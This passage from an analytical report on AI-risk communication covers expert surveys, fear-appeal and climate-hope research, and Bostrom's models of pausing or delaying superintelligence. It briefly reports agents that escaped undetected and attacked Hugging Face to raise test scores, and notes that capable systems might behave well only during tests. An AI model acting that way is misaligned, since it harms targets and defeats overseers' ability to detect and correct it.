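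### Audiences not yet reached and concern that fades

If newcomers respond most, the value of the next warning depends on how many important people are still newcomers. Even among AI experts, a surprising number are. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, how well they knew "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the argument that AI could be dangerous without anyone intending harm. Field reports in his summary that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but one of his tables implies that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but most clearly did not know the idea well.

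These experts had heard that AI might be dangerous, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks, and 35 per cent thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Explaining the ideas might raise concern, or people who are already concerned might read about them. Field's sample makes it harder to tell, since only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

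Field also tested whether reading could change participants' views. He randomly assigned them to read one of four short texts, including a summary of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, an ordinary news article about AI. The readings changed their views very little. Random assignment makes this a better design than the Harvard survey, but with fewer than 30 people per text, Field could have missed a modest effect. Experts may also need more than a short passage to change their minds. The difference between this result and Harvard's fits the idea that an hour of argument and questions can persuade people when a page of text doesn't, but the two audiences were so different that this is a guess.

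MIRI does not expect to persuade most AI experts and does not think it needs to. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the people who advise them, especially those with experience in national security. It also wants to reach the general public, because elected officials want to please voters. These audiences differ in how far their views can shift and in how much their concern can achieve. A large group of newcomers at a lecture may change their minds more than a few legislative aides would, but the aides might help write a law.

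New officials keep arriving, and people who were once worried may stop thinking about the danger. MIRI plans for this by producing lasting material, such as books and a website, as well as interviews and social media posts that respond to the news and remind people of its message. Reminders can matter a lot near a threshold. In the numerical example, twenty warnings bring the chance of action to 46 per cent. If everyone then falls silent and concern drops by a tenth, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. A warning that only maintains concern would show no effect in a before-and-after survey, even though it might be preventing that loss.

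It is not clear how fast concern about AI fades. In Gallup's polls, worry fell for two years while AI advanced, but the question covered much more than extinction. Surveying the Harvard audience again after six months would have been more useful than another poll.

### The gap between concern and policy

People who want more warnings often point out how little governments have done. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, who responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Ansari was calling for action, but if so many warnings from insiders have not produced a law, one more may not either.

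The gap may exist because concern is still too low to prompt action, in which case more of it would help, or because something else is blocking action, in which case more concern would change little. Bernie Sanders suggested one such obstacle in a Senate speech on 2 December, when he urged Congress to stand up to hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying from technology companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he also cited polling in which 81 per cent of Americans said that Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI. If lobbying can defeat a majority of that size, raising it to 85 per cent will probably not help, and making legislators fear for their seats might help more.

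Sanders's speech is evidence that researchers' warnings reach politicians. He quoted several researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he also told colleagues it was time for Congress to start listening to experts. But he had proposed a ban on superintelligence in September, so by December the experts were supporting a position he already held.

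Control of the Senate will also change in January 2027, when Democrats take over, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* describes them debating how to regulate AI quickly. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants a special committee on AI and strong requirements for outside evaluation. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, opposes the new committee but hopes both parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. Senators like these seem to accept that there is a problem but disagree about what to do. A researcher who knows the subject could tell them whether an evaluator should be able to block a model's release, which they will not learn from a general warning.

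Some companies have gone further than Congress. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei has worried about AI risk for years, so we can't assume that anyone else's warnings led to these steps. A six-week delay at one company will also reduce the risk very little if nobody uses the time to make the next model safer and rivals carry on. The day after the announcement, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled an AI model that anyone can download and a chip to make AI run faster.

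Even so, a late warning can have more effect than earlier ones. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) compares his resignation with Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, the departure of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in 2024, and a joint letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in July 2026. None of these had quite the same effect, although Hinton and Sutskever were far more famous than Coxon. Within days of his resignation, Watson's *Warum die Angst vor der Superintelligenz wächst* told Swiss readers that fears of humanity's destruction had received an enormous boost.

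Politicians responded too. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by 15 September, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed their superintelligence ban and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress had passed neither measure when Sanders gave his speech in December.

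Coxon's resignation disproves any claim that each warning must have less effect than the last. It does not show that the average warning is still worth giving, because people remember the one that spread, not the hundreds that went unnoticed. He was also lucky in his timing, and the same words might have drawn little attention a year earlier. He resigned weeks after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and on the same day that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

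### Repeating a conclusion and reporting new evidence

Coxon's conclusion was old, but people learned something new about Anthropic when he resigned. He said his colleagues seriously believed AI could kill everyone, and two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said, as Fortune (2026) reports. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment science. Many readers had suspected that such talk was marketing, and they now had testimony from people with little to gain by it. So the case is better evidence for the value of new information than for that of repetition.

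The July attack on Hugging Face is a clearer example of new evidence. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, hundreds of agents escaped undetected and coordinated the attack to get better test scores. Researchers had argued for years that an AI with an ordinary goal might take harmful steps nobody had asked for. Sceptics could call this speculation until July. After that, they had to explain why the attack did not count as evidence, or why it would not happen again with more capable systems.

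Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI companies cannot reliably contain their own agents, and that an attack like this one is three times as likely if they cannot. Learning of the attack should raise the listener's estimate to about 43 per cent. Another essay by someone who has warned about AI for ten years should leave the estimate at 20 per cent unless it contains a fact or an argument new to the listener, because that person would have written it whether or not companies could contain their agents.

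An old warning is new information to people who have never heard the argument, which is one reason newcomers responded most at Harvard. Repetition can also remind people of something they believe but have stopped thinking about. It does neither for an expert who has carefully considered the argument and rejected it, and who needs evidence about the particular point of disagreement. The attack would be relevant to the 35 per cent of Field's experts who thought that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, because people have to notice what an agent is doing before they turn it off.

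The attack is much weaker evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, because the agents were pursuing test scores and people eventually found out what they had done. A researcher who presents it as proof of coming extinction overstates the evidence. Newspapers report such incidents anyway, so the researcher adds most by explaining what the incidents do and do not imply.

MIRI has a serious objection to waiting for evidence of this kind. It chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because other groups were already doing so and partly because it thinks the most worrying abilities cannot really be demonstrated until it is too late. If MIRI is right, incidents like the July attack can show that companies lose control of today's agents, but until it is too late, the case that a superintelligence would kill everyone will have to rest on argument.

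## What do frightening and hopeful messages do to an audience?

Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone will never study the argument closely, so how a warning makes them feel may matter as much as the reasons it gives. A common worry is that fear paralyses people, in which case a warning could raise concern but reduce action. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about smoking, disease and other health risks, and climate researchers have more recently tested hopeful ones.

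### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people about a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* outlines an influential theory of how people respond, the extended parallel process model. According to the model, people who take a threat seriously then consider whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting would protect her lungs but also that she could never do it.

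People who feel threatened try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, if they believe that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. If they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message. A parent who reads that superintelligence might kill her children, and can think of nothing to do about it, may comfort herself by dismissing the writer as a crank.

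Researchers have tested a weak and a strong version of the idea that fear appeals need to offer a remedy. The weak version is that a fear appeal works less well without one. The strong version is that a fear appeal without a remedy backfires, leaving people less willing to act than if they had never seen it. If the strong version is true, it is bad news for anyone who warns about AI, because an ordinary reader can do so little about superintelligence.

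### What experiments on fear have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

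Fear appeals work, but their average effect was modest (d = 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the more frightening message was closer to the recommended attitude or behaviour than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, and messages without one still had an effect of 0.21. This supports the weak version of the theory and counts against the strong one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired, though they did backfire in some individual experiments. In one on bulimia, with only 22 people in each comparison, Smalec and Klingle (2000) found that the fear appeal pushed people away from the recommended behaviour when the message made getting help sound hard,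 and strongly towards it when the message made it sound easy.

In 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). The margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could still have helped or hurt. This result doesn't show that MIRI's blunt style fails, because a blunt warning differs from a cautious one in what it claims as well as in how frightening it is, and experiments on flossing or seat belts can't test the effect of different claims about AI.

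The effects did not obviously fade either. In the 27 samples that researchers measured more than two weeks later, the effects were no smaller than in samples measured on the same day. But the samples came from different experiments on different subjects, so this is only weak evidence that the effects of fear last.

A later meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, covered only intentions and behaviour. Across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, the average effect of fear appeals was 0.31. This result does not independently confirm the earlier review, because Albarracín worked on both and only 15 of the comparisons were new. The later review also found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said the remedy works, compared with 0.18 when they did not mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the remedy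 made no clear difference, but hardly any experiments have tested such reassurance on its own, so it may still be useful.

A researcher who warns about AI would therefore do better to name a measure, such as compulsory safety tests, and explain how it would reduce the danger. Telling readers how easy it is to write to their representatives may add less.

These experiments will miss much of the harm if frightened people mainly respond by looking away, because people in a laboratory usually read what the experimenter gives them, whereas people at home can close the article. Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples, so some of the effect may come from anger or disgust.

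There is less evidence about how fear appeals affect behaviour than about how they affect attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the same share of each group got vaccinated. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) pooled eight tests of behaviour and found no significant effect overall. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

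### Climate change and hope

Climate change is more like AI than smoking is, because one person's choices barely affect it, governments have to act, and much of the harm lies in the future. Climate researchers have also run "intervention tournaments", which test many messages against one another under the same conditions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues held one across 63 countries, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024).

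*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes such a test. Researchers randomly assigned 51,224 people in 60 countries to one of 11 interventions or to reading a passage from a literary text. They then asked how far people agreed with statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency", and whether they supported nine policies, including higher carbon taxes. Finally, people could choose to get trees planted by doing a tedious task, which involved searching through numbers for certain combinations.

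The tree-planting task matters because it takes effort, unlike agreeing with a statement. A frightening message might change beliefs or spread widely online without making anyone work harder on the problem. Popular messages can also be useless. Environmental agencies and charities promote carbon footprint calculators, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes a tournament in which this feedback did not change behaviour. People who write warnings about AI have no better reason to trust their intuition about how an audience will respond.

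Some climate campaigners worry that hope makes people complacent, and call it "hopium". Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined 46 studies to test whether hope is linked to engagement with climate change (including action, willingness to act and support for policies). More hopeful people were slightly more engaged (a correlation of 0.18), but the link depended on what they were hopeful about. People were much more engaged if they were hopeful about what they could do themselves (0.40), and much less engaged if they were hopeful that climate change was not really a problem (−0.40).

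Correlations like these do not show that hope causes action, since taking action may itself make people more hopeful. In experiments, hopeful messages raised engagement only slightly, with an average effect size (d) of 0.08. Two studies of in-depth programmes found a much larger effect of 0.49, but these appear to be the two studies in the review that had no control group and only compared people before and after. The Harvard audience study has the same weakness.

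Messages that society could solve the problem had almost no effect (0.05). This fits poorly with the advice from health research to tell people that the remedy works. A vaccine that works protects the person who gets it, but a climate policy that works may make people feel they can leave the job to others. Messages about what people could do themselves had a slightly larger effect (0.18), though only two studies tested them.

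Hopeful messages about climate change are about people's ability to deal with the danger, while those about AI are often about the technology's benefits, such as a cure for cancer. Hope for those benefits might persuade people to protect that future, or it might persuade them that there is little to fear. It made Bostrom more cautious, but readers who remember only the cure for cancer may respond more like the people who hoped that climate change was not a problem, who were the least engaged. The climate studies cannot show which response is more common.

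### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They were making a common charge, that warnings about extinction distract people from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's book and one by the physicist Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories that make superintelligence easy to talk about. The academic added that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

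*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk must first have some effect, such as more hype and investment or more influence for technology executives, and that effect must then draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT could have caused the investment, and faster development could then have caused the worry about existential risk. According to the paper, though, very abstract talk about future systems could distract people somewhat if it explicitly played down current harms.

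In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about those harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

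Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. So a few headlines can raise concern a little, at least for a few minutes.

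Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about it rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because the headlines made them warier of AI in general. The best evidence that existential risk distracts from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

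In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. American polls from 2026 show the same order after two more years of warnings, which suggests that the warnings had not distracted people from other harms.

But critics also worry that warnings about existential risk distract governments and funders, and a survey of the public cannot show whether they do. People can rate every danger as serious, but governments and funders have limited money and time. A foundation that gives a grant to alignment research cannot spend the same money on work against biased hiring software, and a minister who spends a summit on extinction has less time for misinformation. To find out whether this distraction happens, someone would need to trace grants, parliamentary hearings and regulators' staff over several years, and work out whether money for existential risk was new or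 came from other AI work.

The experiments also don't show which messages lead people to support regulation or a pause. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development and about AI policies, but their article focuses on how people judged the risks. Someone can come to see AI as more dangerous and still oppose a pause. A good test would give some people only a warning, others a warning and a specific proposed measure, and others a warning and a description of AI's benefits. It would then ask everyone about particular policies and give them a chance to act on their views in a way that takes effort.

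### How far results on health carry over to AI

Most of the evidence on fear appeals comes from dangers that people can reduce by themselves, for example by getting vaccinated. Individuals have no similar way to protect themselves from superintelligence, so the average effect of about 0.3 is probably too high for AI. Both large reviews break their results down by topic, which gives some idea of how much the topic changes the effect.

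| Subject of the message | Effect (d) in Bigsby and Albarracín | Effect (d) in Tannenbaum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Vaccines and other disease prevention | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Smoking | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Alcohol and drugs | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Driving | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dental hygiene | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Environment and society | 0.06 | 0.24 |

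The environment is the closest of these subjects to AI, and the reviews disagree about it. In the earlier review, frightening messages about the environment worked nearly as well as those about smoking, but in the later one they had almost no effect. The earlier review counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour, so these messages may change what people think more than what they plan to do. But the figures for cancer differ even more, and each review had only about a dozen results on the environment, so it would be rash to rely on any single row.

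Personal control does not explain the whole pattern either. Messages about teeth do badly in both reviews, even though anyone can floss. Perhaps tooth decay isn't frightening enough. None of these subjects combines an extreme threat with almost no control for the reader, as a warning about extinction does.

Some findings probably still apply to warnings about AI. These warnings are unlikely to backfire with most audiences, and they will probably work better if they include a believable remedy. They will probably change opinions more than behaviour. Fear appeals had twice the effect when they asked people to do something once (0.43) as when they asked for a lasting habit (0.21). This is mildly encouraging for campaigners, because signing a petition or voting in a particular election is a single act, though the person who does it will rarely see any result.

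AI may be an even harder case than climate change. People can at least cut their own emissions by burning less fuel or eating less meat, but hardly anyone trains a frontier model. Almost everything an ordinary person can do about existential risk from AI depends on influencing others, usually a government. A campaign that asks readers to support one bill, and reports how many others already have, would give them more reason to think their part mattered. This is an inference from research on other subjects, and a campaign could test it cheaply.

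### Officials and engineers

Very little of this research involved people who can pass laws or change how a company builds AI, so claims about how fear affects lawmakers rest mostly on theory or anecdote. More than half of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review consisted of university students. Geiger and colleagues found too few studies of political leaders or businesspeople to say whether hopeful messages work differently on them.

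The theory gives some reason for optimism about officials, who can do much more about the danger than the public can. A senator can sponsor a bill or question a chief executive under oath. If frightened people avoid a subject when they feel helpless, a senator who has a workable proposal should be less likely to avoid it. But officials hear alarming claims from many groups that want something, and they have staff to check those claims. A vivid description of extinction may impress them less than it would a student, and they may care more about whether a measure would work and who else supports it.

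AI engineers can act even more directly, since they can change what they work on, refuse a task or resign in public. They also know enough to find flaws in an argument. The short readings that Field gave to AI experts hardly changed their views, and some of the written comments suggest this was because they found the reasoning weak. More frightening language would not have answered one expert's complaint that a reading extrapolated from past progress in much the same way as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who reasoned that computers would match human intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

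In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong found a similar pattern in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break guests' arguments into premises, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the danger is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

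Someone like LeCun does not need to hear how terrible extinction would be. If anything changes his mind, it will probably be evidence that a failure could be irreversible, and a hopeful message would do no better unless it addressed the same point. But podcast guests are not typical engineers, and the reasons people give in public are not always their real ones. An engineer may cite doubts about forecasts but stay in her job because of her salary or loyalty to her colleagues, and a better forecast would not change that.

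## Could too much concern prevent beneficial AI?

Most people who warn about AI worry that governments and companies will do too little. Bostrom has also worried that alarm could grow until nobody ever builds superintelligence. By his definition, that could itself be an existential catastrophe, so a warning that made it more likely would add to the kind of risk it was meant to reduce.

### From stigma to a permanent ban

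Bostrom told Read in 2023 that people like to move in herds, and he feared they would all rush to say bad things about AI. The technology might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, and a permanent ban might follow. He called the result a "permafrost". He thought it unlikely, but he believed that every path to a really great future eventually leads through superintelligence, so losing it for good would be a tragedy.

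Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing suggests how a temporary halt might become permanent, which he did not explain in the interview. Officials could put off superintelligence each time the agreed date arrived, like a swimmer who balks at cold water, waits a minute and then feels the same reluctance. Even officials who did not waver like this might keep delaying if those in charge were always fairly young and healthy, because such people gain from waiting a few decades. By then, a new generation of healthy officials would have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks that competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he is less confident of this if a single international body controls the timing.

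The risk that a pause becomes permanent therefore depends on who stops. A company with a lead of a few months can use that time for safety work, but its pause ends when a rival catches up. A national government can hold out for longer while developers elsewhere continue. Only a tightly enforced worldwide agreement would stop the work everywhere. Such an agreement, which MIRI wants, would give the best protection against a reckless launch, but it is also the most likely to lead to a permanent halt. Bostrom adds that the institutions needed to enforce it might push the world towards totalitarianism.

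He also thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement wins it by stigmatising the idea of superintelligence. If he is right, a researcher who asks for a pause until developers pass particular tests is less likely to cause overshoot than one who calls the technology evil, even if both frighten people equally.

A permanent worldwide ban on AI still looks unlikely, since the US government refuses to slow down and very few Americans want to stop AI altogether. But a disaster that killed many people could change this quickly, and concern that had seemed too low to do harm might then rise well above the ideal level.

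### How small a chance of a ban would matter

Even an unlikely ban can cancel a real gain in safety. An example with invented numbers shows how. Let success with AI be worth 1 and a catastrophe be worth 0. Let n be the chance that nobody ever builds advanced AI, c the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if somebody does, and v the value of never building it. The expected value of the future is then

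V = (1 − n)(1 − c) + n·v

Suppose that n starts at 1 per cent and c at 20 per cent, and that never building AI is worth nothing. Expected value is 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.792. More concern then improves safety work and cuts c to 18 per cent. If it also raises n to about 3.4 per cent, expected value is 0.966 × 0.82, which is 0.792 again, so the 2.4-point rise in the chance of a permanent ban cancels the benefit of the safety work.

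The result changes a great deal if a world without AI is worth something.

| Value of never building AI (success = 1) | Chance of never building it that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% |
| 0.7 | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

In the last row, building AI was worth only 0.8 on average to begin with, because of the 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even if a ban were certain, people would be no worse off than before concern rose.

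Bostrom's remark about great futures implies that v is close to zero. Someone who expects humanity to last a very long time and cure most diseases without superintelligence would set v much higher. This disagreement matters more than the exact chance of a ban, and no experiment can settle it.

Pessimists about AI also have less reason to fear overshoot, even if they assign no value to a world without AI. Suppose concern cuts the chance of catastrophe from 95 to 93 per cent. That raises the chance of success by two fifths, from 5 to 7 per cent, and the chance of never building AI would have to reach 29 per cent to cancel the gain. So Yudkowsky and Soares, who think doom is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon, can consistently worry much less about overshoot than Bostrom does.

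Nobody knows how much each warning changes n or c. But the two don't have to rise and fall together, because many measures that make AI safer, such as alignment research and testing before release, don't require anyone to give up on building it.

### Would facing AI first lower the total risk?

A world without superintelligence would still face other dangers. Bostrom told Read that humanity might go extinct through synthetic biology without ever getting its chance with AI. If people decided to wait a thousand years, he thought, civilisation would probably not stay on track for that long. Even if other dangers had only a one in a thousand chance of destroying it each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the thousand years.

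His argument for facing AI early depends on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advanced biotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) another 10 per cent, and superintelligence 20 per cent. If humanity meets them in that order, its chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and a safe one protects people from the other two, the chance rises to 80 per cent, even though no single technology has become safer.

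In this example, AI should come first only if arriving early does not raise the risk from AI itself above 35 per cent, because a higher risk would cancel the gain.

Another problem is that AI does not arrive all at once. Systems well short of superintelligence may help people design new pathogens, in which case faster AI development would bring the biological danger sooner instead of producing superintelligence first. Bostrom lists more lethal bioweapons among the ways such systems could make the world more dangerous. He takes this as a reason to keep any late pause short, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone can choose to face AI first and biotechnology afterwards. The argument for facing AI first is much stronger against a halt that stops only AI than against one that also brings strict controls on dangerous biology.

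### Risky surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a different case against long delay, based on the people who die while humanity waits. Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and probably only months to live. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but if it works, the patient gains many healthy years.

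The paper starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

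(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97 per cent.

The general condition also allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years without changing the quality of life, the limit would again be 97 per cent. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be two thirds.

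Most of the 97 per cent limit therefore comes from assuming very long lives. But even 20 extra years would give a limit of one third, which is far more risk than most people would accept from a new technology. The limit also does not depend much on everyone getting the treatment. If only half of the survivors lived for 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, it would still be 94 per cent.

### How long to wait

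Nobody has to choose between now and never, since people can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's first model of this choice, the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. Ordinary deaths continue in the meantime. The launch date that gives people the most years of life is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

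For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would remove about two more percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die of ordinary causes during that year, and most of them would have lived if the launch had gone ahead and succeeded, so the gain from waiting equals the loss.

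Bostrom also calculates the best delays for people who care less about the distant future. The table gives the best delays at discount rates of zero and 3 per cent a year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 20% starting risk | 20%, discounted | 50% starting risk | 50%, discounted | 80% starting risk | 80%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | At once | At once | At once | Never | At once | Never |
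| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 29.1 years | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay in launching AI makes sense when the danger is great and safety research reduces it steadily but slowly. If the research is quick, a short delay is enough, and if it is nearly useless, waiting achieves little. Discounting the future favours delay because it reduces the value of living for centuries but hardly changes the weight given to dying soon. If life would be much better after a successful launch, though, discounting can favour launching earlier, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

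Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. This holds up well if safety research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the best wait is then 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with it. It is 6.7 years if life afterwards is also twice as good, and 8.4 years if people also care somewhat less about each extra year the longer they live. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best wait is zero without discounting and 29.1 years with it. It returns to zero if life afterwards is also twice as good, and is 4.4 years if people also care less about each extra year. When safety research is slow, the best wait therefore depends almost entirely on how people value future years. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so nobody knows which case applies.

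The risk can also remain high after the delay. In the last of those four calculations, people launch AI when the risk is still about 21 per cent if research removes a tenth of it each year, and about 48 per cent if research removes a hundredth.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's later models let the speed of safety research vary. Before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have such a system, they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this stage. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on.

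This makes a short pause just before launch especially valuable. In one scenario, a capable system is five years away and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. Bostrom finds that if the risk today is 20 per cent, developers should pause for 3.6 months once they have the system. If it is 50 per cent, they should pause for 1.3 years, and if it is 80 per cent, for three years. If they could also choose when to get the system, developers facing a 20 per cent risk would do best to get it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. They would get the benefits years earlier and miss only the slower research done before the system exists.

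He advises developers to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should also use evidence to decide when to launch. In a further model, they test the system's safety repeatedly, launching soon if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

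Much of Bostrom's case for haste depends on his assumption about the size of the windfall. A highly capable system might also learn to behave well during tests, so the last months before launch would reveal less than he expects. And slowing down at the end is much harder than speeding up at the beginning, because developers would have to stop when they were closest to the prize and their rivals were about to reach it. Bostrom acknowledges that any lead today is only a few months. OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back models in 2026, so late pauses are possible, but rushing to develop a highly capable system and then failing to slow down would mean following only the worst part of his advice.

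### What the critics say

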